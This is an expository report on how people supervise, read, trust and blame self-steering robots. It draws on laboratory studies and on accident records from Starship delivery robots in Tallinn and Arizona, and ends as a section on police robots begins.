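Self-direction lets one operator look after several robots, and the usual estimate of how many is called fan-out:

FO = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can be left alone before it needs help, and interaction time (IT) is how long each intervention takes. While one robot runs by itself for NT, the operator has time to help NT/IT others, so fan-out is NT/IT + 1, including the robot that is running. If a robot can work by itself for 120 seconds and each intervention takes 20 seconds, fan-out is 120/20 + 1 = 7.

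This figure assumes that the operator is never idle and that the robots need help one after another at intervals of exactly 20 seconds. Each robot runs for 120 seconds and then receives 20 seconds of help, and seven 20-second interventions fill that entire 140-second cycle.

Real robots will sometimes need help together. If smoke fills a building and confuses all seven at once, the last one waits two minutes while the operator deals with the other six. Requests also bunch up by chance. Suppose the running times and interventions vary randomly around the same averages, following exponential distributions, and the operator helps one robot at a time. Queueing theory then gives the share of the time in which none of N robots needs help:

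p₀ = 1 / Σ [N!/(N − k)!] × (IT/NT)ᵏ, with the sum running from k = 0 to k = N

For seven robots, p₀ is about 0.19, so the operator is busy 81% of the time. When a robot needs help, there is a 74% chance that the operator is already helping another one. The average wait is 32 seconds, which is longer than the intervention. On average, only 4.9 robots are working, instead of the six given by the simple formula. With four robots, the average wait falls to 11 seconds.

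A robot can wait for half a minute without harm in an empty car park, but not if it is blocking a fire exit. Fan-out is therefore best treated as an upper limit, and a cautious employer would plan for fewer robots than the formula gives.

Loss of awareness lowers the limit further. An operator who switches to a robot they haven't looked at for two minutes must first work out where it is and what it was doing. If this adds 10 seconds to each intervention, fan-out drops from seven to five. More autonomy can also fail to raise fan-out. If an improved robot runs for 240 seconds instead of 120, but its problems are rarer and stranger and take 40 seconds to sort out instead of 20, fan-out stays at seven.

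Isaacs and colleagues cite predictions that one officer could eventually supervise dozens of patrol robots. By the same arithmetic, if each intervention takes 20 seconds, a fan-out of 24 requires each robot to run for 460 seconds, or nearly eight minutes, without help, which may be easy in a quiet warehouse but hard on a crowded street.

### Predictable and legible motion

Bystanders have only the robot itself to go on. In 2013, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished two properties of motion that help an observer. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, define them as follows:

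- Predictable motion matches what an observer would expect, given that they know the robot's goal.
- Legible motion lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently from the motion.

For predictability, the observer knows the goal and expects the robot to take the most efficient path, the one with the lowest cost C. For legibility, the observer has seen part of the path and infers the goal from it, picking the one with the highest probability P(goal | path so far).

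A robot crossing a lobby towards one of two doors shows how the properties can conflict. The doors are 10 metres ahead, one of them 2 metres to the left of the robot's starting line and the other 2 metres to the right. An observer who knows that the robot is going to the left door expects it to drive straight there. An observer who doesn't know has to guess, and Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, model the guess as

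P(goal | path so far) = exp(−C(goal)/λ) / Σ exp(−C(g)/λ)

where the sum covers every possible goal g, and λ is larger the less attention the observer is paying. Let C be the detour in metres that the path so far would mean for each goal, and let λ be 0.5. After the robot has driven 3 metres straight towards the left door, the observer gives that door a probability of 65%. If the robot instead sets off at 30 degrees to the left, the probability after 3 metres is 82%. The exaggerated start adds only 22 centimetres to the trip, but anyone who already knew the goal would find it slightly odd. For a distracted observer with λ = 2, the two figures drop to 54% and 59%, so exaggeration helps less.

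According to Goyal and colleagues, participants in the original experiments watched the first part of a recorded reaching motion, guessed which object was the target and rated their confidence. Dragan and Srinivasa used motions by a simulated point, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. They found that legibility and predictability conflicted in practice as well as in theory. Some exaggeration of the motion helped people read the goal, but too much confused them and lowered their confidence.

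People who can infer a robot's goal more quickly do not necessarily feel safer around it. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of humanoid research, reports that legible motion by the robot HERB cut the time people needed to infer its goal in a shared task by 33%, but did not make them feel safer.

### What a pedestrian needs to know

Goyal and colleagues question whether the robot's goal is the right thing to reveal to a person walking towards it. Someone who meets a robot in a corridor mostly wants to know which side it will pass on.

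The researchers tested this in a hallway built in a laboratory, 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. Each of 45 participants walked back and forth placing stickers on easels, while a slow wheeled robot, the Hello Robot Stretch 2, drove towards them on every crossing. The robot steered itself in all five conditions but used a different strategy in each. For every encounter, the researchers measured how long before the closest approach the expected gap between person and robot settled above 0.8 metres. A longer time means the two had resolved earlier how to pass each other. Participants also rated the robot's competence on a nine-point scale.

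| What the robot's motion signalled | Seconds before closest approach | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| A passing side, reinforcing the one that was already emerging | 1.63 | 5.75 |
| A passing side, chosen from the person's predicted path | 1.16 | 5.66 |
| A passing side, picked at random in advance | 1.22 | 5.05 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 | 5.05 |
| Its destination | 0.08 | 4.62 |

Signalling the destination came last on both measures. The robot could only be heading for the far end of the hallway, so the most efficient path was also the most legible. The path therefore had both of Dragan's properties, but participants still complained that the robot "took the same path I was moving". Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that a robot can be perfectly predictable about something the pedestrian doesn't need to know.

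Early signalling seems to help by itself, though people may also have liked robots that followed the local custom of passing on a particular side. Such a custom did exist, with 69% of encounters ending on the same side. But the robot that picked its side at random went against the custom about half the time and still settled encounters much earlier than the robot that signalled nothing. For the two strategies that responded to the person, it is harder to separate the effect of clear signalling from that of politely getting out of the way.

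Another 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. The reinforcing strategy still settled encounters about 2.4 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.8 seconds for the robot that signalled nothing, but participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the strategies. A questionnaire alone would therefore not have shown that people walked more smoothly next to the clearer robot.

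The participants in both groups were young, with average ages of 22 and 24, and met one robot at a time. The robot moved at only 0.33 metres per second, about a quarter of the K5's top speed. It is still unclear how much warning people need from a faster robot in a crowd.

### Guessing what a robot dog will do

Observers have more to interpret in a quadruped, because its legs and body move even when it is only standing or turning. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) tested how well people predict a quadruped's next action. In an online experiment, 210 people each watched ten short videos of Boston Dynamics' Spot in situations such as turning or meeting a pedestrian at a crossing. They chose what the robot would do next from six options and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

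With no signal, about 14% of people's predictions of what Spot would do were correct, compared with about 17% expected from random guessing among six options. Yet their average confidence in these answers was 4.7, somewhat above the middle of the scale, so many did not seem to realise that they could not predict what it would do.

Body language such as leaning into a turn raised accuracy to about 44%, but average confidence was slightly lower, at 4.2. Lights brought accuracy to 58%, spoken announcements to 82% and written ones to 88%. The announcements stated the action, for example that the robot was turning left, so those scores partly measure whether people can read or hear. The scores would probably be lower on a noisy street or among people who speak different languages. Cohen and colleagues warn that online videos may overstate how well such signals work in person.

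*Safe Spot* (Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues, 2024) found that people rated a robot as safer when its posture was "submissive" rather than "dominant", but did not move around it any differently. In the experiment, 21 volunteers each walked past Spot 32 times, either head-on in a corridor 1.2 metres wide or at a crossing. The dominant Spot trotted on extended legs with its arm raised, while the submissive Spot crawled on bent legs with its arm retracted. Because gait, height and arm position all changed together, the experiment can't show which of them affected the ratings.

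People who had already encountered Spot in person felt less safe around it than people who had not, the opposite of what Hashimoto and colleagues had expected. This is weak evidence against the hope that the public will relax once it gets used to robot dogs, because the comparison involved only 11 people with such experience and 10 without it.

Results from outside the laboratory are consistent with the findings on posture. Chan, Siddiqui and colleagues (2023) studied 222 people who came across a quadruped in a real setting, and found that dog-like movements gave them a better impression of the robot than its standard motion did. The effect of a visible human controller is less clear. *What's That Robot Doing Here?* tested whether signs of human control, such as a leash, changed how people saw an autonomous quadruped, in experiments with 26 and 22 participants. In interviews, people reacted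 well to having another person present, but the survey results did not match the interviews.

Whether a robot has legs can affect how much people trust it, independently of its autonomy. In *Can Quadruped Navigation Robots be Used as Guide Dogs?* (2022), blind and low-vision participants followed both a quadruped and a wheeled robot. They reported a lower workload with the wheeled robot and, outdoors, trusted it significantly more. This result may not extend to people who merely walk past a robot, because they don't feel its gait as someone following a guide robot does.

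### When people believe a driven robot is autonomous

Experimenters sometimes secretly drive a robot that participants believe is steering itself. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, did this with a wheeled robot and 32 volunteers in a hallway 3.2 metres wide. An operator drove the robot past each volunteer five times, at 1.4 metres per second for half the volunteers and 2.8 metres per second for the rest.

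Average comfort was 4.04 out of 5 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher one. Comfort also fell sharply when the robot came within about half a metre. The lower speed is close to the K5's top speed, so these results suggest most people could tolerate a patrol robot passing at a reasonable distance. The volunteers were mostly in their twenties and already inclined to trust robots, which probably raised the scores.

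All the volunteers accepted the robot as autonomous, which fits the suggestion that a bystander can't easily tell who is steering. This doesn't rule out an effect of steering on comfort, because Jafari and colleagues did not compare a driven robot with one that steered itself, or tell some of the volunteers about the operator. An experiment would need to vary both the steering and what people believed about it to separate their effects.

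### Following a robot that has already failed

Over-trust means relying on a robot more than its performance justifies. The best-known experiment on over-trust also used a hidden driver. Robinette and colleagues ran it at Georgia Tech, which describes it in *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

The 42 volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. Then artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot, now lit up in red, directed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in through.

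The volunteers followed the robot no matter how badly it had performed beforehand. They questioned it only when it made an obvious mistake during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. This surprised the researchers because participants in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes.

Robinette and colleagues suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. The volunteers also knew they were in a study and may have doubted that a university would put them in real danger, and the experiment can't rule this out. It also does not show that people trust robots more than they would trust a human guide in the same position, because none of the volunteers had a human guide.

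In a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner, one of the researchers, still held that people tend to over-trust robots during evacuations. The wider literature is more mixed. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites studies in which trust rises and falls with a robot's performance and others in which people quickly come to trust it too much. It also reports that people in emergencies tend to form crowds and follow them calmly. Someone in a crowd might therefore follow the other people instead of the robot.

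The results suggest that people do not always become suspicious of a robot after seeing it fail. A police department or building owner should therefore be wary of relying on bystanders to recognize a malfunctioning robot and ignore it.

### Who gets the blame

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) points to a series of experiments in which people blame robots in certain contexts, though many philosophers think it absurd to do so. The experiments measure whom people blame and what makes them change their minds, not whether the blame is deserved, which is a philosophical question.

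*Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006) was an early study of how a robot's autonomy and transparency affect the way people assign responsibility. *Who is responsible?* (2025) summarises later work as showing that people hold robots more responsible when they assume the robots are more autonomous, but it also cites a study in which people assigned more responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency.

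Furlough, Stokes and Gillan (2021) had 164 people read about accidents involving a person and a robot, and divide the blame among the person, the robot and the surroundings. Participants gave a robot described as non-autonomous almost as little blame as the surroundings, and one described as autonomous almost as much as the person. NC State's press release, *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, states that participants usually blamed the autonomous robot. This probably overstates the shift, since the study's abstract reports slightly more blame for humans overall.

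According to the press release, the two descriptions also gave the person different roles, operating the non-autonomous robot but only monitoring the autonomous one. Readers might therefore have blamed the monitor less because the monitor did less, not because the robot was autonomous.

Dawtry and Callan (2024), in *Hazardous machinery*, avoided this problem by changing only how the machine was described. In their first experiment, 145 people read short accounts of accidents, such as one in which a metal rod on a production line impales a worker's shoulder. The accounts were identical except that some attributed the accident to an "autonomous robot" and others to a "machine". Calling the device an "autonomous robot" raised blame for it by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. Blame for the manager in charge of safety changed by only 0.03 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero.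 A second experiment, with 143 people, confirmed the effect on blame for the device.

In the third experiment, 282 people read about an armed military robot whose gunfire led to a girl's death. When the description made the robot more sophisticated, average blame for it rose from 2.95 to 3.53. Blame for the commanding officer stayed at about 5.0, and blame for the operator did not change significantly (4.90 to 4.73). In both versions, people blamed the officer and the operator considerably more than the robot.

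Other experiments have found that blame does shift between parties. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies, with 628 participants in total, that used scenarios in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants judged both by whether they had broken a norm, and blamed human and machine offenders about equally. In the third study, the more participants blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

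People can also blame the maker. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick compared harm by human drivers and soldiers with identical harm by autonomous cars and robot soldiers. People blamed human drivers more than those who merely used an autonomous car. As the human became less involved, blame shifted towards the manufacturer and the technology company's executives. A company might still avoid some of this blame by making its product seem human. In an international experiment summarised in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, some scenarios gave an AI system a name, age, height and hobby. When people thought the AI had a more humanlike mind, they tended to blame it more, and to blame the company less if they had to divide the blame.

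How researchers measure blame may explain part of the disagreement. Dawtry and Callan's participants rated each party separately, so they could blame the robot more without blaming the manager less, which is impossible when participants have to divide a fixed amount of blame. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because McManus and colleagues report that their results held across different measures of blame.

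The more important difference is probably the human's role in the story. Dawtry and Callan kept the human's duty fixed and told readers that the manager was directly responsible for employees' safety. McManus and colleagues varied how involved the human was. On this reading, a more autonomous robot gets more blame, but the humans get less blame mainly when they have less to do with what happened. In practice, greater autonomy and less human involvement usually go together, since a robot that directs itself allows the person to do less.

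### What imagined scenarios can show about accountability

Most of the evidence on blame comes from people reading a few sentences about a fictional accident. This is a good way to isolate the effect of a single word, and field studies could hardly do it as well. It also gives some idea of how the public, and perhaps jurors, might first react to a real robot accident.

The first reaction is only a small part of accountability. A robot can't lose its job or compensate a victim, so a blame rating of 3.5 out of 7 for the robot doesn't determine who will answer for the accident. The scenarios also supply facts that a real investigation would have to establish and the parties might well dispute, such as which mode the robot was in and whether a supervisor had time to intervene.

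People may also behave differently when the harm is real. In the evacuation experiment, people in a smoky building did the opposite of what participants in simulations had done. Fewer experiments on blame have used real stakes than imagined scenarios, but those that have suggest that people blame machines in real situations too. In one described in the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), a humanoid robot called Robovie wrongly scored a scavenger hunt and denied participants a $20 prize. Most argued with it, and 65% said afterwards that it was at least partly to blame.

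*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) describes an experiment at a German university that used monetary rewards to measure blame. Participants could do a task themselves or delegate it to another person or a machine, and their later rewards depended on the outcome and on who had caused it. After a bad outcome, people who had delegated to a machine were treated better than those who had caused it themselves, but people who had delegated to another person were not. The machine was not a mobile robot and the sums were small, but the result is a reason to take seriously the worry that organisations could use machines to deflect blame.

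### Where the results agree and pull apart

In all three areas, people's beliefs about a robot can differ considerably from what it is doing. Cohen and colleagues' viewers were fairly confident about movements they could not predict, and the evacuees followed a robot they had watched fail. In Dawtry and Callan's first two experiments, changing a label was enough to change the blame. Several experiments on "autonomous" robots are also limited because they test how people respond to what they believe about the robot. A person steered the robots in the evacuation and in Jafari and colleagues' hallway, so neither experiment can show how people respond to decisions a robot makes itself.

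The results also differ on whether self-direction makes robots harder to predict. The experiments on automation suggest that it does for supervisors, who lose track of the task as they do less of it. For bystanders, predictability may depend more on what the robot decides and how clearly it signals the decision. Participants in Goyal and colleagues' experiment preferred the robots that chose a passing side in response to them over the one with a side fixed in advance, and found them easier to deal with, even though these robots made one more decision during the encounter.

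The sharpest conflict is between awareness and blame. A supervisor who mostly watches is likely to notice a failure late and be slow to understand it. But if Dawtry and Callan are right, people will blame whoever has the duty to keep the robot safe just as much when the robot is more autonomous. McManus and colleagues, however, found that less involvement brought less blame. No experiment described here tests both effects together. Doing so would require having people supervise a robot through a real failure and then asking others to judge them.

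## Field records and accident reports from self-steering robots

Laboratory experiments are usually too short to catch rare failures. Field records cover months or years of ordinary use, and the most informative ones include the distance, hours or number of trips over which the failures occurred. Accident reports seldom include this. They describe a single event in much more detail, often with conflicting accounts from several people, so they are more useful for learning how a failure happened than how often such failures happen.

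### Robots underground and in forests

DARPA ran its underground robotics competition, the Subterranean Challenge, from 2017 to 2021. Each team had one human supervisor for its robots. Radio signals travel badly underground, and once a robot was out of range, its supervisor could no longer watch or redirect it, so the robot moved from supervisory to executive control. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most teams in the final, including the winners, used legged robots for at least part of the work. This is good evidence that legs help underground, but weaker evidence about self-direction, because every team faced the same shortage of supervision.

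Mattamala and colleagues later took ANYmal, a quadruped that the winning team had used, into forests. They ran five campaigns in Finland, Switzerland and Britain between May 2023 and July 2024. The robot had to find the trees in a plot and measure their trunks with a laser scanner. Foresters otherwise do this on foot with tape measures or scanning equipment.

The operator marks out an area on a laptop, and the software fills it with a back-and-forth path, like a lawn mower's, without checking whether the robot can get through. As it drives, the robot maps a 4-metre-wide square around itself, divided into 4-centimetre cells, and uses the map to find where it can drive and steer round obstacles. If the surroundings don't match the plan, the mission-planning software changes the route. The operator can stop the robot at any time, edit the plan and resume it.

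An operator can therefore predict which strips of forest the robot will cover and in what order, but not which way it will go round a fallen trunk. The robot has no information for that choice until the trunk comes within its map, which reaches only two metres in each direction if the robot is at the centre. An earlier forest project avoided some of this uncertainty by having Spot follow paths that people had set in advance. Both robots are quadrupeds, so the difference in predictability comes from how much of the route each one chooses.

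ANYmal surveyed plots of up to one hectare in under 30 minutes and typically measured trunk diameters to within 2 centimetres. Mattamala and colleagues still count navigation in forests and the robot's estimate of its own position among the unsolved problems. They also describe assessing autonomous systems as a challenge in its own right. For example, a robot could finish a survey in 30 minutes with no help or with somebody rescuing it every five minutes, so a good measure of autonomy also has to count the interventions and record what caused each one. Forest plots also have few bystanders, so even a perfect record there would be little evidence of how a robot behaves on a pavement.

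### Delivery robots with help on call

Delivery robots have a much longer record among the public. The largest fleet belongs to Starship Technologies, whose six-wheeled robots carry food and parcels along pavements. According to Enterprise Estonia's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*, Starship has 2,700 robots at more than 270 locations and plans to have 12,000 by 2027. In Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026), Starship reports 11 million autonomous deliveries and 24 million kilometres in seven countries, or about 2.2 kilometres per delivery.

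An "autonomous delivery" can still involve a person. Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's head of operations, told Estonia's public broadcaster that the robots generally move by themselves, but that an office team takes over if necessary. In ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, he adds that the company does not watch its robots constantly, because doing so with several thousand of them would be physically impossible and economically unsustainable. On the scale of four degrees of self-direction, a Starship robot is under executive control for most of its journey and may switch to something closer to teleoperation when it gets stuck. The total of 24 million kilometres includes travel under both kinds of control.

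Some robots wait a long time for remote help. *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* (2024), from the American technology news site 404 Media, cites the site's earlier finding that robots at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte regularly spent as long as 15 minutes at traffic lights, apparently until a remote worker could help them across. Such a wait is a nuisance, but it means the software had at least detected a problem. Remote help offers no protection when the software misreads its surroundings and detects no problem, because nobody receives a request.

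### A red light in Tallinn

Around 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a Starship robot working for Bolt, a ride-hailing and delivery company, drove onto a pedestrian crossing in central Tallinn and collided with a city bus. The bus driver and other road users said the light was red, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*.

El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* gives the fullest version of Starship's explanation, which is that the robot misread the signals. It was dark, a lit billboard stood behind the traffic lights, and from the robot's position the pedestrian signal lined up with the vehicle signal, which made the two harder to tell apart. Aaviksoo said that the robot's light sensor had also not worked properly, and that the absence of vehicles approaching the robot may have influenced its decision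 to cross. But a bus was approaching, and it is unclear from this account whether the robot failed to detect it or detected it too late.

Engineers often use two checks so that one can catch errors the other misses. Here, the robot could check both the signal and the traffic. If each check fails once in 1,000 crossings and the failures are independent, both fail together only once in a million crossings. But suppose a fifth of crossings take place in the dark, and each check fails independently once in 200 of those and never in daylight. Each still fails once in 1,000 crossings overall, but both fail together once in 200,000, five times as often. Starship's robots observe their surroundings with several cameras, so darkness could plausibly weaken both checks at once.

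Nobody seems to have been supervising the robot when it crossed. Aaviksoo said that it contacted the office team after the collision. This fits a weakness of relying on robots to call for help, since a robot that misreads a red light as green does not detect a problem to call about.

The robot caused most of the harm indirectly, when the bus driver braked hard and several standing passengers fell. Tallinn Transport (TLT), the city's transport company, said up to nine people were injured. Nobody on board asked for an ambulance at the time, though one passenger later complained to TLT of health problems. The driver was too shaken to finish the shift.

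TLT and Starship then disagreed about whether the robot had left the scene. Andrei Novikov, a TLT board member, told the Russian service of ERR, the public broadcaster: "The robot fled, if you can put it that way." Aaviksoo said the office team's task was to move the robot out of the road, and that the robot waited by the kerb for about ten minutes. Both accounts can be true if the police took more than ten minutes to arrive. The bus had also left, because the driver and TLT's control centre had agreed that it should continue its route. ERR News reports that Starship took the bus's departure and the lack of emergency vehicles as a sign that the situation was clear.

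If Starship's account is right, people in an office were responsible for moving the robot, so leaving the scene may well have been a human decision, although "fled" suggests that the robot chose to go. The office team also knew less than a driver at the scene would have. Maria Pashkevich, head of road safety at Estonia's Transport Administration, said an operator who can recognise that someone has been hurt, for example through a camera, must notify the emergency services. The passengers who fell were inside the bus, where the robot's cameras were unlikely to show them.

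After the accident, TLT filed a police report, and Starship began an internal investigation and promised changes, mostly to its software. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a register of robot incidents, Starship also rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated. Injured passengers can claim from the bus's insurer regardless of who caused the accident, so they don't have to establish why the robot crossed before getting compensation. The insurer may then try to recover the money from the robot's owner.

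### What 4,000 safe crossings show

Aaviksoo called such accidents rare and said that Starship's robots had crossed the same junction successfully more than 4,000 times. One accident in about 4,000 crossings is a rate of 0.025%, but an estimate based on a single accident is very uncertain. If the crossings are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly one accident in 160,000 crossings to one in 720.

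The estimate is too pessimistic for Starship's robots in general, because nobody would have asked about this junction if a robot hadn't crashed there. But the figure of 4,000 also looks better than it should. A robot that safely crosses an empty road on a red light may count as a success even though it has made the same mistake. Daylight crossings are also weak evidence about a failure that darkness helped to cause. To find out how often its robots misread this signal, Starship would have to check the colour of the light at each crossing and count the crossings made after dark separately.

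An earlier collision in the city happened in daylight, at 1.44 p.m. on 22 April 2020. A delivery robot was waiting on a pavement while a bus turned right in front of it. The driver told Rus.Postimees, the Russian-language edition of an Estonian newspaper, that a third of the bus had gone past when the robot set off and drove into it. The robot hit the right-hand wheel and was scratched, but continued its journey. Nobody was hurt. The driver said a company representative first insisted that such a thing could not happen, and accepted that the robot was at fault only after seeing the camera footage.

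The newspaper also told motorists that there was no point in stopping for a waiting robot, because it would take so long to recognise that the car had stopped and set off. The robot's caution made it harder for people to coordinate with it. Drivers who stop for a pedestrian expect the pedestrian to cross, but if they have learned that robots don't, they may be less prepared for one that does.

### A reversing robot in Arizona

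On the morning of 22 September 2023, a Starship robot knocked down Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University. Two security cameras recorded the accident. The report by Van Buhler (2023), the university police officer who attended, includes police analyst Jeffrey Nix's description of the footage.

The robot was travelling west along the pavement outside a multi-storey car park. It stopped, moved forward about four feet, then suddenly reversed to where it had been. Van Buhler notes that a vehicle was trying to enter the car park at the time. The robot stayed still while someone walked past in front of it, then set off west again. Perez waited for it to pass and walked behind it. When she was almost directly behind the robot, it reversed again and knocked her onto her back. It drove forward several feet, reversed towards her as she lay there, and stopped before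 it reached her. It then left in stops and starts, and a car entering the car park almost hit it.

It is unclear what the robot sensed. A Starship spokesperson told 404 Media that the robot touched a pedestrian at extremely low speed after detecting an oncoming vehicle. But Van Buhler observed that when the robot changed direction "the second time when it struck Perez", no vehicle was trying to enter and nothing appeared in front of it. Nix saw only one impact, so this presumably refers to the reversal that knocked her down. The two accounts are compatible if the robot detected a vehicle that wasn't there, or one the security cameras didn't capture.

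The designers might have been able to predict the robot's behaviour if it was backing away from a vehicle, or from something its software classified as one. Moving back from an approaching car makes sense as long as nobody is behind the robot. The behaviour was much harder for Perez to foresee. She let the robot go by and then crossed behind it, as a careful person would with any vehicle moving forwards. Her only warning was the robot's earlier reversal, which she may not have noticed and which would have helped only if she had guessed the reason for it.

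The public record does not establish whether the robot reversed on its own. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong*, which is based on court records, Perez has sued both Starship and an unidentified remote operator. She alleges that the operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her path. The security footage would look the same in three different cases. If the operator steered, this was an accident under teleoperation. If the operator only watched, it was a failure of supervision. If the operator was attending to something else, the robot was in effect under executive control.

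Arizona law requires companies to have an agent who actively monitors such robots and can take physical control of them. A Starship employee told Van Buhler that 19 of the company's robots were out that morning. The claim that someone should have intervened depends heavily on how many people were monitoring those robots and how closely, which neither the report nor the news coverage establishes. If one person watched all 19 in turn for five seconds each, each robot would go unwatched for 90 seconds at a time. The recording, from the robot's arrival to its departure, lasts a little over three minutes.

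Van Buhler saw a four-inch cut on Perez's arm and reported that she had back pain and trouble walking. According to the lawsuit, doctors later diagnosed a spinal fracture, and her lawyers describe a lifelong impairment (KYMA, *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries*, 2026). A robot can cause an injury like this at "extremely low speed" because most of the damage comes from the fall. Speed limits therefore reduce the danger to older people less than one might expect.

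More than three years later, responsibility for the accident is still unsettled. Van Buhler recorded no crime, and the police neither charged nor cited Starship. A company representative asked for Perez's details to offer her insurance information and "promo codes" for the delivery service. She is now suing for negligence and for strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a dangerous defect even if it took care. Starship denies liability, according to *Robot nije stao ni nakon pada žene*, a report in the Serbian newspaper Kurir. The company argues that Perez contributed to her own injuries and that some of her health problems predate the accident. The first hearing is due in February 2027.

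### Who holds the evidence

The cameras outside the car park show what the robot did, but only Starship's records could show what it detected and who was in control. The company told Van Buhler that its footage would be available about 24 hours after the robots returned to their dock. KYMA reports that Starship gave the police video from the robot, but the copy of the police report that the university police released in July 2026 mentions only the request for footage and has no later entry about it.

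Robots can record a lot even when their cameras are off. 404 Media reports that two students at the same university took a Starship robot into their dormitory. The company had no video because the robot was idle, but its data showed the robot moving vertically, which matched the police's account that the students had put it in a lift. The police arrested both students. Similar data from the accident, with a log of any commands from the operator, might well settle whether a person or the software made the robot reverse.

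404 Media also reported that Starship asks university police forces to make the company their immediate point of contact after any incident, so that it can "lead" the investigation. The company can interpret its own logs faster than an officer can, but this arrangement also gives the party that may have to pay the first look at the evidence. Investigators had footage from the bus's own camera in Tallinn and from a university camera in Arizona. Without it, they would have depended largely on witnesses' memories and whatever the company chose to release.

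News reports add errors of their own. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) refers to "at least nine" injured passengers in Tallinn, whereas TLT had said up to nine. It also mentions the allegation that the Arizona robot rammed Perez repeatedly as she tried to get up, but the analyst who watched the footage saw the robot stop before reaching her a second time. Both discrepancies make the robots seem more dangerous. Anyone who counts injuries or collisions from press articles will tend to overcount them in famous accidents and miss accidents that nobody reports.

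### Accidents missing from the statistics

Official statistics can miss even serious accidents. Shortly after the Tallinn collision, Pashkevich said that her administration's database contained no accidents in which a delivery robot was involved and people were hurt. She added that this did not mean there had been none, since people may not report some incidents to the police.

In Arizona, the police did write a report, but they filed it as a "field contact" with an injured or ill person, so a search for traffic collisions might not find it. The accident became widely known because 404 Media obtained the report through a public records request and published it in 2024. The lawsuit brought the accident back into the news in 2026.

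Near misses are even less likely to enter the record. The Arizona footage shows at least two. The robot reversed towards Perez and stopped short, and a car then almost hit the robot. The police recorded them only because someone was already lying on the ground. Otherwise, the robot would have driven off and nobody would have saved the recording. Engineers learn a lot from near misses because they usually far outnumber accidents, but the company that runs the robots may be the only organisation able to count them.

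The OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026) records robots that broke glass panels in cities including Chicago, without injuring anyone. An AI system wrote the summary and attributed the crashes to navigation failures, although one of the collisions is described as "alleged" on the same page. Such entries are useful for finding cases to investigate, but are poor evidence of what caused the collisions.

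These gaps make it very hard to calculate an accident rate. If the accidents in Tallinn and Arizona were the only ones in which Starship's robots injured anyone, the rate over 24 million kilometres would be one per 12 million kilometres. If nine others went unreported for each of these two, the rate would be one per 1.2 million kilometres. News reports aren't enough to tell these possibilities apart, and the total distance is the company's own figure.

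### Comparing self-steering robots with human drivers

Even an accurate accident rate would not show whether self-steering makes robots more dangerous, because that depends on how well people would have driven the same robots. Remote drivers also have accidents. On 23 July 2026, a taxi from the company Bliq collided with another car at a junction in Tallinn while an operator drove it from about 15 kilometres away. IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* reports that the operator had stopped at a red light and then driven through the junction. Other traffic blocked the view between the taxi and a vehicle in the bus lane. Nobody was hurt, and Bliq said the taxi's systems had worked normally.

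The two Tallinn crashes differ most clearly in how easily the responsible person could be identified. Estonian law treats the taxi's remote operator as its driver, with full responsibility for the vehicle, so it was clear from the start who was responsible. After the delivery robot's crash, the police and insurers first had to work out what the robot, its operator and the bus driver should each have done. The crashes don't show which kind of control is safer, because a taxi on a main road and a small robot on a pavement face different hazards, and one crash of each kind is almost no evidence of crash rates.

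A delivery company could better compare human and software control using its own fleet, because its robots switch between the two. But people tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, and the comparison would have to allow for that. If software drives 99 kilometres of quiet pavement for every kilometre a person drives, and the person's kilometre is mostly blocked paths and confusing junctions, the person could have more accidents per kilometre despite being the better driver.

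The timing of a takeover affects whether the operator or the software is blamed for a collision. If the software drives a robot into the road and an operator takes control a second before a bus hits it, the collision will count as human error in a log that records only who was in control at impact. A fair comparison would randomly assign robots to human drivers or to the software, run them on the same routes, and count every takeover as well as every collision.

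## Robots in police operations

American police mostly drive ground robots remotely into places where someone may be armed or something may explode. A few forces also let robots patrol public areas on their own. In the most serious case, in Dallas in 2016, police killed a man using a robot that made no decisions about where to go or whom to harm.

### The killing in Dallas

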